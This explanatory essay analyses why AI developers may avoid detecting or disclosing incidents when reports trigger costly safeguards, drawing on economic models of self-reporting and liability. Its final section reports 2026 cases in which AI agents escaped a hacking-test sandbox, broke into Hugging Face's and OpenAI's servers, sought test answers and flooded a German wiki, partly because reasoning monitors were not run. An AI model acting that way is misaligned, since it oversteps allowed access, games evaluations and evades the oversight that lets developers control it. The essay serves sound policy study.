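# Incentives to avoid detecting AI incidents when reports trigger costly safeguards

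## How harm reports can trigger safeguards, and how incidents go unrecorded

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system caused harm or acted against its developer's intentions, and sending those records to a regulator or a public database. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long used similar records to find and fix problems, but the practice is new in AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and (from 2027) New York had laws requiring AI-specific reports.

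If enough incident reports oblige a developer to restrict a model or add expensive monitoring, the developer has a financial reason to keep reports low. It can do so by making the model safer, but also by detecting fewer incidents, counting fewer of those it detects, or not disclosing them. Because the developer usually keeps the logs and runs the investigation, these alternatives to making the model safer are available and often cheaper.

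### If-then commitments and their triggers

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that specified safeguards must be in place if a certain condition is met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the usual form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. Karnofsky calls the condition that triggers the safeguards a tripwire.

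The primer's main example is a model that could talk a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Safeguards become necessary when this person would have a substantial chance of succeeding with the model's help, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

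The large developers' safety frameworks mostly follow this pattern, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their triggers as predefined capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, requires safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026, when it paused work on its coming model Astra and said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI released the model about a month later, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The rule did not require anyone to have been harmed, so preliminary evidence of the model's abilities was enough for the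 pause.

A harm-based trigger takes effect only after people have been harmed, or at least after incidents have occurred. Under a hypothetical rule, a developer that records more than 30 incidents in a quarter of its chatbot encouraging self-harm must withdraw the model from minors until an outside auditor clears it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, based on how banks track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which an absence of incidents would be weak evidence for relaxing limits on AI development.

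Some thresholds that sound harm-based do not depend on reports of actual harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) classes Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as outcome-oriented because it activates on additional expected harm at severe scale. A developer can forecast expected harm without any incident reports, so the threshold gives it no direct reason to avoid recording incidents.

Developers can also game capability triggers by testing half-heartedly. The primer warns that a model may seem to lack an ability and then show it under different prompting. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a test, but there is usually no way to recover an incident that nobody logged.

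### The appeal of harm reports, and their lateness

Real events appeal to rule-makers because tests are an imperfect guide to risk. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, concedes that an AI that passes a capability test in a controlled setting may not materially raise risk in the world. Test designers also look only for dangers they have thought of. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting largely because it lets regulators learn about harms that have occurred and sources of risk no one anticipated.

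For some harms, there is little evidence besides reports of the harm itself. The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than planning ahead. A chatbot that gives bad advice to distressed users poses this second kind of risk, and noticing it requires counting incidents.

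Waiting for harm reports delays safeguards. Safety engineers call a measure of harm that has already happened a lagging indicator, and a measure of the conditions that precede harm a leading indicator. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classes the share of safety-critical alarms that staff test on schedule as a leading indicator and the number that fail in use as a lagging one. The guide warns that learning of a weak control from a major accident is "too late and too costly". This objection is decisive in the weapons example, because even one confirmed report would be too many.

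Hopkins (2009), a sociologist of industrial accidents, thinks the distinction matters less than its popularity suggests. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, he shows that the HSE guide itself draws it inconsistently. He judges an indicator by whether the events it counts happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. If they do, counting failures is the best measure of safety. For example, if Chinese coal mines doubled their audits and miners kept dying at the same rate, safety would not have improved. But a meaningful rate can't be calculated for events that are years apart. By that standard, a harm-based trigger could work for frequent, moderate harms from chatbots but would be nearly useless for catastrophes.

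Incident counts also have to measure the right hazard. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the site's recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average. Meanwhile, spills and other losses of containment, the events that lead to explosions, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

Hopkins warns that once consequences attach to an indicator, managers have a reason to manage the indicator instead of the hazard. He considers failure counts fairly resistant to this because understating them takes some dishonesty, whereas a manager can shorten a training course to raise the number of people trained and feel fine about it. Failure counts are less resistant for AI. People at a refinery notice a fire without looking for one, but an AI agent's misconduct may sit in logs that nobody opens, so managers can keep the count low without lying by having fewer logs read.

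### From incident to report

*Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) adapts a model from Australian work to explain how workplace injuries go unrecorded. Cases pass through a series of filters before they reach national statistics, and each filter lets through fewer cases, generally the more severe ones. Three filters matter most for an AI developer.

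The developer has to look for incidents through monitoring, log review and investigation, which together make up its detection effort. This effort is seldom complete. For example, monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two cases that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) in *Deviant Machines*.

After finding a harm, an organization still has to count it as an incident. Azaroff and colleagues describe a plastics plant whose human resources manager recorded an injury only if it required hospitalization, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. Deciding what counts as an AI incident leaves similar room for judgment. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. Gomez and colleagues point out that each image might be rated as moderate harm while all of them together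 are rated as severe. The images could count as one incident, thousands or none, depending on the definition.

Finally, the developer has to report the incident to someone outside the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can collect the most comprehensive data on their own systems but have poor incentives to share some of what they learn.

Put together, these stages give an identity:

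reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share classified as incidents × share disclosed

Each share is a fraction of the incidents left after the previous stage, so the equation holds by definition if every report is genuine and comes through the developer. For example, out of 100 actual incidents, a developer might detect half (50), classify 80 percent of those as incidents (40) and disclose 90 percent of those (36). The table varies the first two numbers.

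| Case | Actual incidents | Share detected | Share classified | Share disclosed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Half the harm | 50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Half the detection | 100 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Half the harm, twice the detection | 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36 |

If the safeguards start at 30 reports, a developer can avoid them just as well by detecting half as much harm as by causing half as much. A regulator who sees only the final column cannot tell which the developer did. The result is unfair to the developer in the last row, which made its product twice as safe and found every incident but still faces the restriction.

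Halving the share classified or the share disclosed would also give 18, but the developer would know about more of the incidents. A developer that hides an incident can still repair the fault behind it. With detection at 0.25, the developer doesn't know about 75 of the 100 incidents, so it can't make repairs in response to them.

Mengesha and colleagues stress that the number of actual incidents depends on how much people use a system as well as on how often each use does harm. For example, extrapolating from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, they estimated that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the response was harmful or inadequate in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of conversations that went wrong rose by two thirds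 while their share fell from about 60 percent to a third, so a safeguard triggered by raw counts would have penalized growth in use.

The same case suggests how little reaches the public record. The AI Incident Database, which collects incidents largely from news coverage, held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Those twelve represented between 10,000 and 110,000 harms, nearly all from two entries, one of which relied on OpenAI's own statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking. Google had released no comparable data for Gemini by May 2026. By measuring the problem and publishing the result, OpenAI therefore supplied much of the evidence against its industry, and the estimates for its competitors are guesses based on its numbers.

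### What a report can cost

Restrictions are the most direct cost. Delaying a leading model by a month is expensive, and so are the safeguards themselves. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead. In that breach, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breach and the Astra finding in explaining the tighter safeguards, so harm as well as capability can lead a developer to tighten safeguards, even under a framework whose formal triggers are capabilities.

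Lawsuits are another cost. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards, and plaintiffs would want to see a company's own incident records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection for firms that disclose near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Firms would need this protection only if disclosure now carries some legal risk.

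A reported incident can bring bad publicity even if it never reaches court. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which is about India, proposes protecting the identities of reporting organizations so that they don't fear retaliation or damage to their reputation. Companies may also worry that a detailed report will reveal how their systems work, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) links this worry to under-reporting. Companies have these reasons not to report even without a formal trigger for safeguards. A trigger adds another, which depends on a number that the developer helps to produce.

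### Avoidance, underinvestment and honest difficulty

An organization can have a low incident count without acting in bad faith. Some under-reporting of workplace injuries is deliberate. Azaroff and colleagues cite a 1987 National Academy of Sciences finding that several of the largest US corporations willfully under-reported injuries, partly to keep inspectors away. The same article also describes firms that had underinvested in detecting injuries, where record-keepers had no training or other departments never told them about injuries. Other cases go unrecorded even though nobody gains from the omission. In one set of Massachusetts medical charts, doctors, who had no injury rate to protect, had asked only two of 14 patients with work-related asthma about their jobs and had noted work-related symptoms in none.

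Even AI developers acting in good faith have difficulty detecting and measuring harm. A company may see its model give dangerous advice and never learn whether anyone acted on it, because any harm would happen outside its systems. Gomez and colleagues found that it can be impossible to say, for a single conversation, whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that even for a known incident, the number of people harmed may be hard to establish by the time the report is due.

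Reluctance to detect incidents and inability to detect them need different remedies. A safe harbor, a rule that spares or reduces penalties for those who report, gives a developer less reason to avoid detecting incidents but does not help it detect harm outside its own systems. Better detection tools do little if a company does not want to use them.

In practice, there is no clear line between avoiding detection and underinvesting in it. Monitoring costs money, and the return on it falls when the incidents it finds can trigger costly safeguards. A manager who would have paid to monitor 80 percent of traffic may settle for 40 percent without anyone giving an order to look away, and the company's budget documents would look the same as if it were just short of cash. The motive becomes visible, if at all, when the consequences of a report change and detection effort changes with them.

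## Economic models of when it pays to look and to report

A developer whose model may have caused harm must decide whether to look for incidents and whether to report any it finds. Economists have modeled these decisions for polluters, companies whose employees break the law, and countries with disease outbreaks. In several of the models, a rule that strengthens the incentive to report either leaves the incentive to look unchanged or weakens it.

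### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer's model has caused a serious incident this year. Monitoring costs 1 (in millions of dollars, say) and would certainly find the incident. Reporting it triggers safeguards that cost 30. If the developer doesn't report it, outsiders such as journalists or plaintiffs expose it with probability 0.2, and exposure costs the developer 100. The average costs of its three options are:

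- look and report: 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7
- look and hide: 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 5
- don't look: 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4

A developer that cares only about average cost does not look. Even free monitoring would give it no reason to look, because knowing about an incident has no value to a developer that would hide it and do nothing else. Looking and reporting would still cost 6, and looking and hiding would cost 4, the same as not looking.

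Penalizing cover-ups can make a developer report the incidents it finds, but it doesn't make the developer look for them. Suppose a developer that knew of an incident and hid it pays an extra penalty if outsiders expose it. Once the developer has found an incident, reporting costs 30 and hiding costs 0.2 × (100 + penalty) on average, so hiding costs more when the penalty exceeds 50. With a penalty of 60, looking and hiding costs 7.4 on average, and a developer that has found an incident will report it. A developer that never looked has hidden nothing, so its average cost is still 4 and it still doesn't look.

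The penalty changes the developer's incentive to report an incident, a choice it makes after paying for monitoring and learning of the incident. Before that, the developer decides whether to look at all, when it can still avoid knowing.

Companies monitor their products, partly because finding a fault early lets them fix it before it does more damage. Suppose early repair is worth 10 to the developer for each incident it finds. Both options that involve looking then cost 2 less. Without a concealment penalty, the developer now looks, hides the incident and repairs the fault, at a cost of 3. If the regulator adds the penalty of 60, looking and hiding costs 5.4, looking and reporting costs 5, and not looking costs 4, so the developer stops looking. The regulator gets no report in either case, but with the penalty, users also lose the benefit of early repair.

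The penalty stops the developer from looking if early repair is worth between 5 and 15 per incident. Above 15, the developer keeps looking despite the penalty, and below 5, it wasn't looking in the first place. A concealment penalty on its own therefore does the most harm to developers for which monitoring is worthwhile, but only by a small margin.

### What changes the choice

The table sets the value of early repair back to zero and varies the rules.

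| Rule | Look and report | Look and hide | Don't look | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 5 | 4 | Don't look |
| Concealment penalty of 60 | 7 | 7.4 | 4 | Don't look |
| Safeguards cost 10 after a self-report | 3 | 5 | 4 | Look and report |
| Outside exposure rises to 0.4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | Look and report |
| Payment of 16 per reported incident | 3.8 | 5 | 4 | Look and report |
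| Restriction costing 4 for failing a monitoring inspection | 7 | 5 | 8 | Look and hide |
| The same restriction plus the concealment penalty | 7 | 7.4 | 8 | Look and report |

Cheaper safeguards after a self-report give a developer reason to monitor for incidents and report them if the safeguards cost less than 15. A developer that has already found an incident prefers to report it at any cost below 20, but the cost must be another 5 lower to cover monitoring. With a 20 percent chance of an incident each year, the developer pays for five years of monitoring, on average, for each incident it finds. A payment of more than 15 per reported incident has the same financial effect on the developer.

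Outside exposure has to exceed 0.35. Raising it is the only change in the table that makes all forms of silence more expensive without having to establish what the developer knew. Third-party collection, in which a body outside the developer's control gathers reports from users, hospitals or researchers, could raise exposure.

The inspection rule needs the concealment penalty. A standing restriction on developers that fail an inspection of their monitoring makes them look for incidents, but it doesn't stop them from hiding what they find. With the penalty in force, the restriction has to cost more than 3 if the inspector visits every developer, and more than 6 if the inspector visits only half.

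In general, looking and reporting is cheaper than not looking when

chance of an incident × (expected loss from exposure + value of early repair + payment − cost of safeguards) > cost of monitoring.

Leniency alone can't get developers to monitor for rare, severe incidents. If the chance of an incident is 2 percent instead of 20, the expected loss from exposure is still 20 per incident, but only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 overall. A developer would not spend 1 on monitoring to avoid that loss, even if the safeguards were free. A regulator would have to require the monitoring or help pay for it.

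This analysis assumes that the developer knows the probabilities and is indifferent to risk, that there is at most one incident, and that monitoring always detects it. It also assumes that a report spares the developer the loss of 100, though reporting may bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Finally, it assumes that looking does not change the chance of exposure, but monitoring leaves records that employees can leak and courts can demand. If those records raise the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.3, looking and hiding costs 7 instead of 5, while not looking still costs 4. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how strong the incentive is for any actual developer.

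### Lower penalties for those who come forward

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard case for leniency. In its model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines some of them at random and fines those it catches. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller, certain fine and avoids examination. People confess if this fine is no larger than the fine for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the fine for being caught is 100 and the chance is 20 percent, they confess when the smaller fine is 20 or less.

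Such a discount does not encourage more harm, because a person who commits the act expects to pay 20 either way. The authority saves the cost of examining those who confess, and people who dislike risk can avoid the uncertainty of whether they will be caught. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behavior at a lower enforcement cost. The required discount grows as detection becomes less likely. It is 80 percent in this case and would be 95 percent if the chance of being caught were one in 20. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual discounts were often too small.

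They also showed that, when acts differ in severity, the authority should most often examine people who report nothing, less often examine those who admit to something minor, and not examine those who admit to the worst acts. For AI, this would mean auditing developers with empty incident records first, and a developer could not escape audits by confessing to something trivial. A regulator that sends inspectors to the developers that report most does the reverse and makes reporting more burdensome.

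Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance when a firm doesn't realize that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. It routinely fails for an AI developer that has not read its logs. In the worked example, their discount would reduce the cost of safeguards to 20. A developer that had found an incident would then be willing to report it, but not looking would be cheaper, at 4 compared with 5 for looking and reporting.

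A regulator could close the gap by cutting the self-reporter's cost from 20 to below 15. Each incident would then cost the developer less, so it would have less reason to prevent incidents. Alternatively, the regulator could keep that cost at 20 and raise the loss from exposure above 125 for every developer that did not report, including those that never looked. That keeps the incentive to prevent harm, but it punishes some developers for incidents they did not know about.

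A more basic difficulty in applying the model to if-then commitments is that safeguards, unlike fines, are supposed to protect people. Nobody is less safe if a confessor pays a fine of 20 instead of 100. But if the 30 pays for monitoring and access controls that prevent further harm, a regulator that cuts it to 10 leaves users exposed to a model known to be dangerous. The discount would have to come from cutting costs that protect nobody, such as fines or a suspension that outlasts the repair, or from public money that pays for part of the safeguards. How much of the burden falls into those categories will vary by trigger, and where nearly all of it is protective, there is little to discount.

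Handling reports also costs money. Kaplow and Shavell give improper left turns as an example where the paperwork would be large relative to the harm. The same is probably true of minor chatbot errors, and a scheme that required a report for each one would spend its budget on processing reports.

### Liability that discourages monitoring

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines firms that are liable for crimes their employees commit. Under strict liability, a firm pays for every offense that comes to light, however carefully it supervised its staff. Monitoring lowers the firm's expected liability by deterring some employees, but raises it by making the remaining offenses more likely to reach the authorities. Arlen and Kraakman call the increase the liability enhancement effect.

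In their example, five of a firm's employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect each offense with probability 1/5. If the firm monitors, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. With a fine of F per detected offense, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. Monitoring therefore reduces offenses by 40 percent but raises expected fines by 50 percent. A higher fine widens the difference in expected fines, so no fine is high enough to make this firm monitor.

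A trigger based on incident counts works the same way. Suppose monitoring cuts a developer's incidents from 50 to 30 and raises the share it records from a fifth to a half. Its recorded count rises from 10 to 15. If the trigger is 12 recorded incidents, the developer faces restrictions only if it monitors.

The liability half of the economic model applies directly to AI, but the deterrence half applies only loosely. Employees behave better because they fear punishment, whereas monitoring an AI model reduces incidents mainly because the developer fixes the problems it finds.

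Arlen and Kraakman propose holding the firm liable separately for the offense and for failing to monitor, investigate and report. The fine for each detected offense is the harm divided by the probability of detection, using the higher probability with monitoring if the firm has met these duties and the lower probability without monitoring if it hasn't. In their example, a firm that monitors commits three offenses, each with a 1/2 chance of detection and a fine of twice the harm, so it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × 2 = 3 times the harm of one offense. A firm that doesn't monitor commits five offenses, each with a 1/5 chance of detection and a fine of five times the harm, so it expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × 5 = 5 times the harm of one offense. Monitoring therefore saves the firm money whenever it costs less than the harm of the two offenses it prevents.

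The firm must also want to report what it finds. Reporting brings a sure fine of twice the harm, while silence risks a fine of five times the harm, so the firm reports only if the chance of exposure is above 40 percent. If exposure is less likely, the fine for silence must be higher to induce reporting. At some point the firm cannot pay it, and raising it further has no effect. AI companies could reach this limit early, because the harm from a serious incident may exceed everything a young company owns. For firms that might be unable to pay, Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government inspect monitoring periodically and penalize shortcomings before any offense is discovered. The standing restriction in the worked example is a version of this approach.

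They are skeptical of a promise not to use a firm's own findings against it. It would work only if firms believed that officials who know about an offense will ignore it and build their case from outside evidence. With a harm-based trigger, no such promise is possible, because the report itself triggers the safeguards. They also reject payments to firms as a general approach, because payments are expensive and a firm that earned money by reporting its own employees' offenses might encourage offenses in order to report them. The payment of 16 in the worked example doesn't create that incentive, because each reported incident still costs the developer 14. A payment above 30 would make incidents profitable.

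The remedy works only if someone can tell good monitoring from bad. *Organizational Misconduct*, a critique of this kind of liability, argues that courts and agencies can't, and that firms respond with largely cosmetic programs that reduce their legal exposure but not misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman partly agree. They expect courts to have the most trouble where an industry has no standard monitoring technology and where monitoring consists of human effort instead of equipment such as tape recorders. Both conditions apply to AI developers today. An inspector can confirm that a developer keeps logs, but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone reads them carefully or whether an automated monitor flags the right things. Planting test incidents in the logs and counting how many the developer finds might be a better check than reading its policies.

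Still, strict liability may produce no monitoring at all, while Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly specified duty produces some. Their case is stronger for monitoring that employees can't observe. Suppose a firm announces that it will monitor and its staff believe it, so only three offenses occur. The firm now does better by not monitoring, because it expects to pay 3 × 1/5 × F = 0.6F without monitoring and 1.5F with it. Employees know this, so they have no reason to believe the announcement. A developer's published promise to monitor its models has a similar weakness if no outsider can check whether it does.

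### Rewarding an investigation nobody saw

The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that beer spilled during production was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model that is closer to the AI problem than the other two models, because the firm starts out ignorant.

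The firm does not know how much harm it is causing or why, and it must pay to investigate before it can fix anything. If it investigates, it learns both and then decides whether to fix the problem. A regulator may discover the harm in either case, but is more likely to if the firm has investigated, because an investigation leaves behind documents and employees who know about the harm.

Suppose the regulator discovers a harm with probability 30 percent if the firm has investigated and 15 percent if it has not. To make an investigating firm fix every problem that costs less to fix than the harm it does, the fine must be the harm divided by 0.3, or about 3.3 times the harm. But at that fine, a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only half the harm it causes. The investigating firm also pays more often for problems that are too expensive to fix. For both reasons, firms investigate too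 little. A negligence rule, which spares a firm that reasonably left an expensive problem alone, removes only the second reason.

If the regulator could see which firms had investigated, it could charge those firms 3.3 times the harm and the others 6.7 times. Each firm would then expect to pay for the harm it causes. Since a regulator usually can't see this, Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes.

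One uses the way in which the harm came to light. Suppose that 70 percent of investigating firms that get caught are caught through a revealing internal document, compared with 20 percent of the others. The regulator can then set a low fine when there was such a document and a high fine when there was none. The fines that balance are one and a third times the harm and eight times the harm. (The article prints "one-third" for the lower fine, but its own equations require four-thirds.)

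This rule conflicts with the concealment penalty. A document that shows a developer investigated also shows that it knew, and a developer that investigated and didn't report would get the lower fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico accept this because they aim to get firms to investigate. They point out that criminal enforcement, by contrast, treats a firm more harshly if it knew of a harm and did nothing about it. A regulator has to decide whether an internal memo about an incident counts for or against the developer. If developers expect memos to count against them, they will write fewer.

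Disclosure can serve as the signal instead. The regulator charges a firm the amount of the harm if the firm discloses the problem, and 6.7 times the harm if the regulator discovers it. With a 0.3 chance of detection, a firm that has investigated and stays silent expects to pay about twice the harm (0.3 × 6.7), so it discloses. A firm that has not investigated expects to pay the full harm, so it no longer gains from ignorance. This avoids the conflict over memos, because only a firm that has investigated can come forward. But it relies on disclosures being complete. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may report moderate problems to distract the regulator from serious ones. An AI developer that chooses which logs to hand over could easily do the same.

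They call their remaining proposal inverse negligence. The regulator adds a fine when it discovers a harm that the firm would have fixed had it known about it. Firms that investigate never pay this extra fine, because they have already fixed such problems. For a chatbot, the fine might apply when journalists expose a dangerous pattern of answers that a simple filter would have stopped. The regulator would need to know what repairs cost, which is easier to judge for a missing filter than for a fault that requires retraining.

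All three substitutes require the regulator to know how much an investigation raises the chance of discovery. An environmental agency can estimate this from many similar plants. An estimate for AI would be rough, because there are only a handful of leading developers and their monitoring methods change from year to year. The model also assumes that an investigation reveals the whole problem and that a repair removes it. AI developers often find only part of a fault and reduce it without removing it, so a fine based on the model's assumptions would penalize some honest effort.

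US environmental policy has taken a simpler approach. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for firms that find violations through their own audits, disclose them and correct them.

### When silence is costly too

In 1991 Peru reported a cholera outbreak, and its neighbors immediately banned its food. The country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government that has private, imperfect evidence of an outbreak and must decide whether to report it. A report may bring medical help but is also likely to bring trade sanctions.

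Malani and Laxminarayan find that some sanctions encourage reporting. Trading partners know that a country reporting no outbreak may have missed or hidden one, so they may restrict trade before any report. A country already losing trade because of this suspicion has less to lose by reporting. An earlier working paper, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), gives the full model. In it, a country reports an outbreak if the medical help it would receive is worth more than the cost of the additional sanctions that reporting would bring. Under some further assumptions, sanctions on countries that report nothing also lead them to spend more on surveillance, because a country must detect an outbreak before it can report it.

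In the worked example, the same idea becomes a restriction on every developer that has reported nothing, whatever the reason. A developer that has found an incident reports it if the restriction costs more than 10, and developers also look for incidents if it costs more than 15. That 15 is much more than the 3 that was enough when an inspector could identify developers that didn't monitor. The restriction also falls mostly on developers with no incident to report, which is the case in four years out of five. Its main advantage is that it requires no inspector, since customers can impose it by avoiding companies that never disclose anything.

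Two features of the disease model may not carry over to AI. Countries report outbreaks because they get doctors and vaccines in return, but AI developers that report an incident get little comparable help. Without such help, and with no risk of outsiders exposing the incident, the model implies that a developer would report only if staying silent hurt it at least as much as reporting. Malani and Laxminarayan also assume that a country can prove a positive test. If any report at all could satisfy a developer's critics, restrictions on developers that stay silent would lead them to report trivial incidents.

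In this model, better detection can reduce reporting. When tests become more accurate, trading partners have more reason to believe a report, so they impose heavier sanctions after it. They also worry less when a country doesn't report, so they relax the sanctions on silence. Both changes make reporting less attractive relative to silence. Malani and Laxminarayan present the drop in reporting as a possibility, since accurate tests also make medical help more useful. Similarly, a reliable AI incident detector might reduce disclosure if customers and regulators reacted more strongly to each report and took the absence of reports as proof of safety. The risk is smaller if the regulator fixes the safeguards in advance, because the response to a report then can't grow as reports become more credible.

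More accurate rumors are less likely to discourage reporting. A government can't suppress a rumor by declining to test, and a credible rumor raises the sanctions on a country that stays silent. News coverage, user complaints and independent research could serve the same function for AI. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) later examined the question using data on meningitis reports from 54 African countries.

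The working paper assumes that the country cannot affect the chance of an outbreak and that the game is played only once. An AI developer largely determines how safe its model is. It also deals with the same regulator year after year, so it might report a small incident now to earn trust for later, which would make reporting more attractive than it is in the paper's game.

Malani and Laxminarayan also consider voluntary audits that could reveal a country's true risk of an outbreak. Countries with below-average risk would ask for an audit to escape the general suspicion. The remaining countries would then look riskier as a group, so the safest of them would ask for audits too, and so on until only the riskiest remained unaudited. AI developers might volunteer for audits in the same way if an auditor could tell a developer with few incidents from one that had not looked for them.

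## What AI developers looked for, counted and disclosed in 2026

Between July and October 2026, four leading AI developers said they had found, often months later, that their agents had done things nobody had authorized. For some of these incidents, published dates show when the agents acted, when the developer found out and when the public did, which makes clear where each report was delayed. The developers' safety frameworks relied mainly on capability triggers, and a high incident count would not have automatically restricted any of them. The companies instead stood to lose training time, reputation and the goodwill of governments.

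The table dates five cases. All but the last concern OpenAI.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Looking |
| German wiki | From May 24 | Probably June 21 | September 4 | Counting |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 23 | Looking, then disclosing |
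| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | October | Looking |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Months before July | After July 21 | By August 8 | Looking |

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. It did not know which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own, and said so publicly the next day. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had gone looking for the answers.

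Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble almost eight weeks earlier, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the activity that led to the breach began the next day.

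Two failures in looking for incidents therefore held up the report. Staff saw warning signs and did not pass them to people who would have understood them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also acknowledges that the company did not run its automated monitors on these tests. These monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI already used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors it had in July would have done, because OpenAI has since tuned them using what it learned from the incident.

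Deliberate ignorance is a poor explanation for this case, because the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a company has nothing to gain from missing that. The speed of the disclosure is weak evidence of openness, because by July 20 Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces of the attack, and OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. In the terms of the worked example above, the chance of outside exposure was close to one, so reporting was clearly the better option for OpenAI.

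OpenAI also brought in three outside reviewers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI set the terms of the review, Fortune (2026) reported on September 7. The reviewers covered roughly the week of the breach and did not examine the separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They could check OpenAI's account of an incident it had already disclosed but were not in a position to find others.

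### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a site for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when OpenAI's agents first wrote to it on May 24. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts, many of them sharing answers to tasks that OpenAI had set. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages. Someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day.

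Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the posts in late August while searching for unauthorized agent activity, and published their findings on September 4. They took the timing of the June visit as evidence that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki weeks before the report, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. If the researchers are right, OpenAI had detected the incident by late June and did not disclose it for nearly eleven weeks.

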